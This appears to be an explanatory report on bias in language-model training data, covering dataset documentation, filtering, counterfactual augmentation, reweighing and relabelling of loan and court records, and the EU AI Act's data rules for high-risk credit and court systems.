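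Many datasets have little or no documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty dataset card (the site's version of a datasheet), although these datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and found that only 18% documented the source of the data. These figures are more than three years old, so practice may have improved.

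Commercial developers disclose even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data was among the subjects they were least open about. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that recent technical reports still follow the documentation templates but describe filtering only in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality text, which is too vague for anyone else to test.

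Documentation can also be wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two resources whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although their methods sections contradicted this. The documentation for another dataset described 986 items, but only 300 were released. The German Credit dataset's faulty code table is an older example.

Even a perfect datasheet doesn't change a model's output, because the model isn't trained on it. Documentation helps only if someone acts on it. If a vendor states in its datasheet that the corpus contains almost no African American Language, for instance, a court can test the model on witness statements in that dialect.

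### Choosing sources and filters

Some developers avoid sources they expect to be prejudiced. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch-first dataset, mostly uses curated and moderated text instead of Reddit and Common Crawl, in the hope of reducing bias.

Yahia and colleagues examined choices of this kind in their comparison of 25 data recipes, which used models that other researchers had trained on 100 billion tokens each. They scored the models on CrowS-Pairs and on a similar test, StereoSet, where 50% again means no overall preference for the stereotyped version. The table shows overall scores before and after some of the changes:

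| Change to the data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma 1.7 | 56.17% → 56.29% | 60.97% → 60.40% |
| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC, ranked by DCLM's classifier | 56.05% → 59.75% | 61.68% → 63.68% |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline, ranked by DCLM's classifier | 59.15% → 57.30% | 61.92% → 62.92% |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, ranked by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 59.15% → 52.00% | 61.92% → 59.97% |

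Removing Reddit hardly changed the overall scores but did change the scores for particular groups. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, while race scores moved in opposite directions, so a developer's conclusion about race would have depended on which test they used. This disagreement may come partly from the tests themselves. CrowS-Pairs is crowdsourced, and Zhang and colleagues warn that crowdsourced data can be inconsistent in quality and reflect the biases of the people who wrote it.

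DCLM's classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 in another. The results may differ because DCLM-Baseline had already been through a filter of this kind, so the second pass selected from a much narrower range of text. They may also differ by chance. Among the ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in random seed, the score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2). If the larger models vary as much, a fall of 1.85 could easily be luck, and a rise of 3.70 is only moderately strong evidence of a real effect.

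Across all the recipes, CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.77 points, so random variation of 1.21 points would account for nearly half of the variance (1.21² / 1.77² = 0.47). The choice of data probably matters, but a single run per recipe is a poor basis for ranking them.

The 7.15-point fall in the last row is too large to dismiss in this way. But FineWeb-Edu, the corpus this classifier is named after, contains almost no African American Language. A developer could therefore get a better stereotype score with a filter that removes nearly all of a group's dialect, and neither test would detect the loss.

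### Removing toxic text

There is stronger evidence for deleting abusive text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) pre-trained small models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the model's combined bias score on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and made its language skills slightly worse. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed its language skills as much but reduced bias less. This is good evidence that the toxic text contributed to the bias.

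The researchers also asked a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rewrite the toxic sentences without changing their meaning. Language skills improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have introduced its own biases. Keeping the meaning may also have kept some of the original bias, since a claim that the residents of one district never pay their debts is still prejudiced when worded politely.

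In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate way to rewrite text. While one model rewrites a passage, the software compares its word probabilities with those of a small model trained on hate speech. It then suppresses the words whose probabilities are highest in the hate-speech model relative to the rewriting model. The software produces several versions and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

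The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, on the rewritten text. The share of prompts for which it wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42% to 18%. However, the same toxicity classifier helped to choose the rewrites and scored the results, so part of the improvement may come from writing that suits the classifier. The model had also already learned from unfiltered text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers cleaned a whole pre-training corpus.

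Deleting text can also remove harmless writing by and about minorities, as C4's blocklist did. How much is removed depends on the filter. Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters. Of the sentences about Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 99.3%, Dolma's classifier 8.1%, and the HateBERT classifier 0.4%. Looser filters would not fully solve the problem, because 2,948 sentences passed all four filters even though a separate safety model classed them as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people.

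### Can toxic text make a model easier to correct?

A model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pre-trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so any difference came from the 4chan text. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it could identify toxic statements about minorities.

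The added text also made the models' own writing more toxic at first, but easier to correct. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts about 13 demographic groups:

| Treatment after pre-training | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful and unbiased | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Post-training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
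| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes the model's activations while it writes. Li and colleagues find the direction in the activations that best separates toxic from harmless text, then push the activations away from the toxic side. They think steering works better on a model trained on 4chan text because a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure a concept's overlap as the largest value of |*v*·*w*|, where *v* is its direction, *w* is the direction of any other concept, and both have length 1. In a toy model, a rare pattern's overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity's direction overlaps less with others, pushing against it does less damage to unrelated abilities.

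Too much steering still makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the model trained on 4chan, but raised its average loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65. In most tests, the benefit of adding more 4chan text also faded above about 10%.

These results don't contradict those of Trhlik and colleagues, who tested their models straight after pre-training. Li and colleagues also found that toxic text made a model worse at that stage, but they measured abusive language, not unequal treatment. A model can use polite English to recommend refusing a Black applicant, and nobody knows whether training it on more racist text would make that bias easier to remove.

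### Swapping the groups in a sentence

Counterfactual augmentation copies each sentence about one group, replaces the words for that group with words for another, and adds the copy to the training text. For example, a program would change "The bank refused her a mortgage because she had no credit history" to "The bank refused him a mortgage because he had no credit history" and keep both sentences.

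Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences about women's loan applications, 60 of which describe refusals, and 100 about men's, 40 of which describe refusals. A model trained on them will predict refusal more often after "she" than after "he". Adding a copy of each sentence with the applicant's sex swapped gives each sex 100 refusals in 200 sentences, so the model can no longer use the applicant's sex to predict the decision.

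Some swaps produce nonsense, such as "He applied for the loan while he was on maternity leave". Others make a true sentence false, as when "women" becomes "men" in "In the nineteenth century, many married women could not make contracts". A model trained on many such sentences might describe past discrimination as having affected both sexes equally, which would be a serious fault in a tool for legal research. Simple swaps also leave most proxies in place. Replacing "she" with "he" does not remove a link between a neighbourhood and loan default.

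Trhlik and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of sentences to a pre-training corpus, making it about 59% larger. The model learned some features of language more slowly at first, but ended up almost as capable as the original and clearly less biased. Repeating an equal number of random sentences reduced bias only a little, so most of the improvement came from the balance between the sexes rather than the extra text. The pattern was the same with four random seeds.

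They reduced bias more than the simple swaps did by having a language model rewrite the corpus with references to race and gender swapped at random. This also slightly improved the trained model's language ability, perhaps because the rewriting repaired badly written sentences. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to fine-tuning data. It uses a large model to put the swapped sentences in a more realistic context, and drops those on which the smaller model being trained is too uncertain. The paper reports less gender bias with no loss of language ability. A more natural sentence can still be false, so a legal corpus would need a separate fact check.

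### Adding text from missing groups

Swapping words in training text can't add the experiences or dialect of people whose writing is absent. Developers need new text from those people, or they can show the model any existing text by them more often.

Deas and colleagues classed about 281,000 of C4's 365 million documents as African American Language. Raising that share to just 1% would take about 3.4 million more documents. Showing the model each existing document 13 times would have a similar effect, but for many of these texts, native speakers doubted that the writer was a native speaker. The model would therefore learn imitations as thoroughly as authentic text.

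Song lyrics are easy to collect, but Deas and colleagues argue that they don't represent everyday speech and that corpora need other kinds of text, such as natural dialogue. For a lending model, accounts by people who use savings clubs would also help, because articles about the clubs may mention only those that fail. Collecting such material takes time, and the writers may not want a company to train on it.

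Synthetic text is much cheaper. A developer could ask a language model for a million conversations in an under-represented dialect. But *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) warns that machine-generated data may reflect the biases of the model that wrote it, which is a particular problem when the data is supposed to fill a gap. For example, a model that associates African American English with anger could write angry conversations in that dialect. Translated text can similarly carry over assumptions from the original.

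Neither Yahia and colleagues nor Trhlik and colleagues tested adding authentic text by an under-represented group. Such text should help a model understand that group's language, but whether it would also reduce prejudice is an open question.

### Should developers act in pre-training or later?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes to pre-training, because stereotypes form early and post-training leaves most of the underlying patterns intact. Trhlik and colleagues add that later corrections often hide bias from simple tests without fully removing it. There is good evidence about when bias forms, but it doesn't show that developers know how to prevent it. All 25 recipes produced models that preferred stereotypes on both tests.

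Li and colleagues argue that developers should judge pre-training and post-training as one system. On this view, a corpus is good if it leads to a good finished model, even if the model is worse before post-training. Their results are evidence against the assumption that cleaner text is always better, at least for abusive language.

Correcting a model later also takes far less computing than pre-training it again on different data, and adding an instruction to a prompt takes almost none. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took up to 12 hours on 16 high-end processors and used at most 26 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, nearly 600 times as many, so repeating pre-training at that scale to test every idea about the data is impractical.

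The claim that later corrections are more reliable has less support. Instructions to avoid bias worked much better in Bowen and colleagues' test than in Agarwal and colleagues'. Li and colleagues also cite research in which even unintentional fine-tuning largely removed the effect of post-training, so a bank that fine-tunes a corrected model on its loan files may bring back some of the bias.

Trhlik and colleagues propose using small models to find out which changes to pre-training deserve a larger trial. Their model took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with 500 for BERT, a well-known language model from 2018. Across several debiasing methods, changes in the small model's bias and language skills had a correlation of 0.98 with changes in BERT's. This figure probably overstates the similarity, because the statistical method picks the combination of measures that matches best and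 had fewer than a dozen cases. BERT also fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right, so similarity to BERT is weak evidence about the models that banks and courts use. Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming any promising result on larger models.

A company that trains its own model can combine the approaches, for example by balancing its corpus and then using post-training to correct the bias that remains. A bank or court that buys a finished model can't change the pre-training text, but it can test the model's decisions, and it can choose and correct the records it uses for fine-tuning.

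## How can lending and court data be corrected before a model is trained on them?

A bank that buys a finished language model can still correct the loan files it uses for fine-tuning, and a legal-technology company can do the same with court judgments. Either would check who is in the records, trace the source of the labels (the answers the model learns to give, such as "approve" or "repaid"), look for proxies, correct the data, and retest the trained model.

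Researchers have tested most of these corrections on conventional credit-scoring models. There are few tests on language models, and their results are weaker.

### Who is in the records, and what do the labels mean?

A bank can start by counting its applicants by group and comparing approval rates. Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a large gap. Suppose a bank approves 60% of younger men and older women, but only 40% of younger women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each age group, so checking sex and age separately shows no gap. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) reports that the banks and insurers in workshops held by France's financial supervisor in 2025 looked almost exclusively at single characteristics.

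Checking more groups brings more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant gap even if the model is perfectly fair. When groups are small, real gaps are easy to miss. With 100 applicants in each of two groups and approval rates near 50%, a standard test can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 20 percentage points. Chhun and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smallest gap detectable with the data.

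The bank also needs to know what each label means. "Denied" might mean that an officer judged the applicant too risky, or only that a document was missing. Training a model to predict repayment instead of the officers' decisions keeps the officers' prejudice out of the labels, but it leaves the refused applicants without a label.

### Why deleting race or sex isn't enough

The traditional remedy is to delete protected characteristics from the data. Chhun and colleagues consider this largely obsolete because modern models can reconstruct the deleted characteristics from proxies.

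*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) shows that disparities can remain after sensitive characteristics are removed from lending data. In a study of 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, a simple scoring model that excluded these characteristics gave a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group favourable outcomes only 0.67 times as often as other applicants. A neural network predicted default more accurately, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58.

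Deletion has a partial effect on language models too. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, asked GPT-3.5 to predict who earned more than $50,000 in US census data and who would reoffend in the COMPAS data. The table shows the gap in favourable predictions, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Characteristic included | Characteristic deleted |
|---|---|---|
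| Men and women, income | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| Black and other defendants, reoffending | 42.3 | 23.9 |

Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in the data, since even a perfect model would predict high incomes for more men than women. But the census records also had a column that identified people as husbands or wives, so many people's sex could still be determined after the "sex" column was deleted.

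To find proxies, a bank can train a small model to predict race or sex from the remaining fields. If the model does much better than guessing, the bank can remove one field at a time to see which ones the predictions depend on. In free text, it would also have to look for names, pronouns, schools and phrases such as "maternity leave". Deleting every proxy is rarely sensible, because some also help predict risk. An address, for instance, can reveal ethnicity, but it also helps determine what a house is worth.

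The disparate impact remover alters such fields instead. It gives an applicant whose income is at the 80th percentile of her group the same adjusted income as someone at the 80th percentile of another group. Adjusted incomes then no longer reveal an applicant's group, but applicants keep their rank within it. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) also describes a partial version that gives up some fairness to preserve accuracy. The method suits columns of numbers better than documents, because a language model trained on the altered documents would be reading false incomes.

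All these checks require the data that deletion removes. For most uses of customer data, the French firms collected only sex, age and place of residence, so they couldn't directly measure a gap between ethnic groups. A lender can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did, but errors in the estimates make the comparison less reliable. Where the law allows a lender to hold the real data, it can keep them in a separate file for testing and corrections, and leave them out of the text given to the model.

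### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves the records unchanged but makes some of them count more in training. Each record gets this weight:

weight = *p*(group) × *p*(label) / *p*(group, label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. This is the inverse of the ratio inside PMI, so the method weakens associations that are stronger than chance.

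Suppose a bank has 100 old applications. It approved 42 of the 60 applicants in group A (70%) and 16 of the 40 in group B (40%), so it approved 58% overall.

| Record | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 42 | 0.60 × 0.58 / 0.42 = 0.83 | 34.8 |
| Group A, denied | 18 | 0.60 × 0.42 / 0.18 = 1.40 | 25.2 |
| Group B, approved | 16 | 0.40 × 0.58 / 0.16 = 1.45 | 23.2 |
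| Group B, denied | 24 | 0.40 × 0.42 / 0.24 = 0.70 | 16.8 |

The weighted approval rate is now 58% in both groups (34.8 out of 60 and 23.2 out of 40). In fine-tuning, the developer can multiply the penalty for each wrong prediction by the record's weight. A mistake on an approved applicant from group B then carries about twice the penalty of a mistake on a denied one. Alternatively, the developer can draw a new dataset in which records appear in proportion to their weights. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, uses this second method, with a setting from 0 to 1 that helps control the balance between fairness and accuracy.

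### When reweighing is the wrong correction

Reweighing assumes that fair decisions would have produced equal approval rates. This is reasonable if the officers refused group B's applicants out of prejudice and the two groups were equally good risks. If group B's applicants had higher debts, the weights train the model to approve some people who are likely to default, which harms them as well as the bank. One compromise is to calculate the weights within each band of debt or credit score, so that the correction equalises approval rates only among applicants with similar finances. This fails if the scores are less accurate for group B.

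The method also can't identify the people the officers treated unfairly. If ten of group B's 24 refusals were wrong, all ten stay in the data as refusals, each with a weight of 0.70. The extra weight goes to the 16 approved applicants, who may be unusually strong because they had to meet a higher standard. The model could therefore learn that approval is common in group B, but only for applicants with excellent files.

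Small groups make the weights unstable. If the bank had approved only one applicant from group B, that record would get a weight of 17.2, and one person's file would strongly influence the model. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, lists instability as a known problem with reweighing. It adds that the method makes training less transparent because it subtly changes the make-up of the data.

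### Relabelling

Relabelling changes the recorded answers. In the example above, the bank could turn seven of group A's approvals into denials and seven of group B's denials into approvals. That would make the approval rates 58.3% for group A and 57.5% for group B without changing the total number of approvals. The bank would normally choose the cases closest to the cutoff, where the original decision was most doubtful.

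Unlike reweighing, relabelling can correct an unfair refusal, but if the bank relabels the wrong file, it adds a new error to the data. The survey reports that reweighing can preserve more accuracy than relabelling. Alternatively, officers could review the doubtful files again without seeing names, addresses or the original decision. This is slower but better justified, because the officers would correct individual mistakes instead of aiming for equal totals. Other proxies in the file could still influence them.

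### Filling in the missing outcomes

Neither method reveals whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lenders have long tried to estimate this, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests such estimates on unusually good data. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way.

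The researchers trained models with different treatments of rejected applicants and tested them all on the random sample. The last column shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
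| Label them using credit-bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the full pool | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label them in proportion to estimated risk | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Label only the clearest cases | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues found that treating every refusal as a bad loan was much worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. Their own method performed best. It uses a simple model to label only the rejected applicants it is most confident about, then trains a stronger model on the enlarged dataset. The improvement was modest, and using the rejected applicants to test models was more useful. For this, they estimated each applicant's risk from existing scores, drew possible outcomes at random many times, and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in estimating a model's AUC from 0.123 to 0.011.

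These are gains in accuracy, and the study didn't measure gaps between groups. If the existing scores underrate good borrowers in one group, the estimated outcomes will underrate them too.

If a rejected applicant borrowed elsewhere, the lender that refused her can sometimes buy credit bureau data on whether she repaid. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that buying this data is unrealistic for some lenders. The data also doesn't exist for applicants whom every lender refused.

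The most direct solution is to lend to some people regardless of their scores. In *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), an online lender approved every application for three weeks, although it normally approved 37% of first applications. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a Nigerian lender automatically approved a random 4% of new applicants. That study was about borrowers' well-being, but the same design would show whether applicants who are normally rejected repay their loans. The first loans were worth at most about $36, so each default cost little.

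Random approval soon becomes expensive on larger loans. Monedo's random sample had about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. If the average loan was $375 and the lender lost half of it on each default, as Kozodoi and colleagues assume, the extra loss is about $100,000. A mortgage lender could hardly afford the equivalent, and borrowers who default can lose their homes. The lender could instead approve a few applicants just below the cutoff, which would show whether the cutoff is too strict for one group but reveal little about the weakest applicants.

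A simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* suggests why this information matters for fairness. Without it, algorithms designed to be fair did no better for applicants as a whole than one with no fairness goal. The paper's method approved some riskier applicants so that the accepted group looked more like the rejected one, and it was as fair as an algorithm given everyone's true outcome.

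### Synthetic records

If a bank has only 40 files from a group, it could use a generative model to generate 4,000 more. Researchers have found that these synthetic records can make a classifier more accurate when data is scarce, but they often assume that the examples given to the generator are unbiased.

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested what happens when biased data is not corrected. They gave four open language models between 20 and 100 example records and had each model generate 5,000 new ones for each experimental setting. The main datasets covered census incomes, criminal defendants (COMPAS), diabetes and thyroid disease, but not loan decisions. Even a mild skew in the examples distorted the generated data as a whole.

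The researchers describe the output as roughly a mixture of what the model would generate without examples and what the examples suggest:

output ≈ (1 − *α*) × model's own pattern + *α* × pattern from the examples

Suppose a model shown no examples marks 40% of a group's records as defaults, while 20% of the bank's real borrowers in that group defaulted. If *α*, the weight on the bank's examples, is 0.7 and the model copies them faithfully, the synthetic default rate is 26% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20%). The bank has added a stereotype from the web to its own accurate data. Recasens and colleagues offer the formula as a way of thinking about the process and don't estimate *α*.

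They also found that someone who controlled a small share of the examples could make a classifier trained on the output unfair to a chosen group. The classifier's overall performance stayed about the same, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the problem. Cleaning the examples or instructing the model to treat groups equally reduced the gaps, but no defence reliably controlled every measure of fairness. Some harmful patterns remained even when the overall rates were equal, for example when the skew involved a combination of characteristics.

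Synthetic records also can't supply facts that nobody has observed. Repayment histories that a model generates for rejected applicants are only guesses, and a bank that trains a lending model on them may mistake them for evidence.

### Correcting court records

There is less evidence about correcting legal data. A developer can at least count judgments by court, region and year, and compare the counts with official caseloads. Suppose an appeal court decides 5% of a country's cases but supplies 60% of the judgments in a dataset, while county courts decide 95% and supply 40%. Weights of 0.08 for the appeal court and 2.4 for the county courts would restore the real proportions. These weights suit a model that predicts typical outcomes, but a research tool may need to emphasize appeal rulings instead, because lower courts often have to follow them. Weighting cannot recover cases that settled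 or judgments from regions that published none.

Developers can also remove irrelevant personal details, for example by replacing names with "the tenant" and "the landlord". In Harašta and colleagues' custody test, neutral labels for the parents narrowed the gap in three of the four models, but the test changed the question given to finished models, not their training data. Removing details from training data requires legal judgment, because a defendant's age matters in a juvenile case and a victim's ethnicity can matter in a hate crime. As with loan files, the developer should keep the removed details separately for testing.

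A third option is to train on paired versions of cases. Hu and colleagues made such pairs for testing by finding the sentence that stated a particular fact, such as the defendant's sex, and replacing it. Software first looked for an exact match. If it found none, a language model searched for the passage and experts reviewed the result.

A developer could use the same technique to make training data, which would be a form of counterfactual augmentation. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) applies this to conventional classifiers, giving each altered copy the same outcome as the original record. The aim is to satisfy *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which defines a fair decision as one that would be the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Changing one sentence only approximates this, because someone from another group might also have had a different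 job, address or arrest record.

Pairing makes outcomes in the data equal for men and women, but not necessarily fair. Suppose judges gave 90 men 12 months each and ten women ten months each for the same offence. After pairing, the average is 11.8 months for both sexes, so the model would learn to sentence women almost as harshly as the judges sentenced men. The developer also has to keep all versions of a case together, in either the training data or the test data, so that the model isn't tested on cases it was trained on.

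### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, compared eight corrections on seven credit datasets, using conventional models. They looked at gaps between applicants under 25 and older ones, so the results may not hold for race or sex. The table shows the average changes from the two methods that correct the training data:

| | Reweighing | Disparate impact remover |
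|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | −66% | −5% |
| Gap in error rates | −61% | −5% |
| AUC | −3% | +1% |
| Profit | −23% | −11% |

The study also found that a lender using the best combinations of method and model could bring the gap in error rates below 20 percentage points for an average loss of 5% of profit. That is still a large gap, and closing it completely cost more than 35% of profit. The researchers picked the best combinations using the test results, so a lender choosing in advance would probably do worse.

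In Alcarva's study, reweighing raised the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable decisions to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points (on a scale of 100). Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume. This may be right, but profit can fall much faster than accuracy. In the seven-dataset comparison, a 3% fall in AUC came with a 23% fall in profit.

Chhun and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether fairness must conflict with accuracy. Some studies treat the conflict as unavoidable when groups have different default rates, while others find that better data and design can improve both. Blattner and Nelson's work supports both views, since they expected better credit information to help but found that reweighting the existing data made little difference.

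Measuring a model's accuracy against loan officers' prejudiced decisions exaggerates how much fairness corrections reduce accuracy. The measured loss is more meaningful when the labels record repayment, although those labels cover only the people who got loans.

### Do these corrections work on language models?

The experiments on altering proxy fields, estimating missing outcomes and lending at random all used conventional models. Liu and colleagues tried two of the other corrections on GPT-3.5. They resampled the data before fine-tuning, which is similar to reweighing, and this reduced bias less than it did in conventional models. They also reversed the labels of all the examples in the prompt, a much cruder change than relabelling a few doubtful loan files. This narrowed the gaps considerably but made the predictions less accurate, as one would expect when every example is wrong.

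Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to biases that GPT-3.5 had already learned in pre-training. A conventional model is trained only on the bank's records, so correcting them corrects all its training data, but a language model also has associations with names and neighbourhoods that aren't in those records. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the study used general-purpose datasets instead of a bank's own files.

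Trhlik and colleagues reduced stereotypes by adding gender-swapped sentences to pre-training data, which gives some support for using paired copies. But nobody in these studies fine-tuned a language model on paired loan files or judgments and then measured its decisions.

A bank has to retest the finished model even if its corrected records look balanced. Chhun and colleagues advise repeating the training with different random seeds. They also warn that a correction for sex can make a model less fair by age, so the bank should check every group again. It should run these tests on real, uncorrected files. If the bank relabels the test files too, a good score may only mean that the model has learned the bank's corrections.

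## What does the law require of training data and of the decisions?

European law sets rules for training data, while US law mainly regulates lenders' decisions. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require developers of credit-scoring systems and some court systems to examine their training data for bias. In the United States, a CFPB rule in force since July 2026 interprets the main federal law on credit discrimination as forbidding only intentional discrimination. Other US laws still cover some unintended disparities, especially in mortgage lending.

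### What the AI Act asks of training data

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies its strictest rules to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data that developers use to train and test these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose.

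Developers must record where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must also state what they assume it measures, so a developer using arrest records would have to say whether arrests measure crime or police attention. They must check the data for gaps and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases. Article 10 emphasises cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a bank retrains a model on decisions the model drafted.

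Article 10 doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or a minimum number of records from each. Technical standards are supposed to help developers comply, but they are late.

It is also unclear how a developer could apply Article 10 to a corpus it has never seen. If a bank adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score borrowers, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the chatbot's maker to share technical documentation and known limitations with the bank and to give it access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. A bank that ignored such a restriction would still have the provider's duties, but the maker would not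 have to give it this information.

### Which lending and court systems are high-risk?

Credit scoring is on the high-risk list because a poor score can shut someone out of a loan, a home or a phone contract, and because scoring can continue old patterns of discrimination. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* explains that some court systems are on the list because they can affect the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. The European Commission also gives examples for credit. These are some of its classifications in both fields:

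| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Producing a credit agency's score for lenders to use | Yes |
| Helping applicants fill in a form, including feedback on their chances | No |
| Valuing the property that secures a loan | No |
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | Yes |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Yes |
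| Searching a database of judgments by keyword | No |
| Transcribing a hearing | No |
| Proofreading a judge's draft | No |

Some uses outside the high-risk category could still do harm. A chatbot might tell someone from a minority neighbourhood that her chances of getting a loan are poor, and she might then never apply. A valuation model might undervalue houses in that neighbourhood, which would make loans there look riskier. Article 10 would not apply to either system, although ordinary discrimination law would.

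Tools that summarise are harder to classify. The Commission places a tool that only transcribes hearings outside the category, but says this could change if the tool also summarises or selects the key arguments. For decisions on healthcare benefits, it exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption assumes that officials do check the reports. A lender might make the same argument for summaries of loan files.

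Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, having a person make the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems (datenrecht.ch). William Fry expects the guidelines to have significant implications for lenders (*High-Risk AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

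The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit and court systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system that is on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore launch a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting Article 10. Fine-tuning the model on new loan files might count as a significant change in its design, and the model would then have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

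### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A bank can't compare approval rates by ethnicity unless it knows or can estimate its applicants' ethnicity. EU data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models.

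Under this exception, an organisation may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access, use measures such as replacing names with codes, and record why it needed the data. It must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

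These conditions protect borrowers, because a list of their ethnic origins could leak or help someone discriminate against them. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection bodies had asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. But the conditions also make testing harder. A bank may be unable to give the data to its vendor or an outside auditor. If it deletes the data after one correction, it can't easily repeat the test when the vendor updates the model. Repeat tests matter because Bowen and colleagues saw GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap grow within three months.

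Banks can already use Article 4a, more than a year before the high-risk duties begin. For organisations other than providers of high-risk systems, it permits looking for bias but does not require it.

### The public summary of training content

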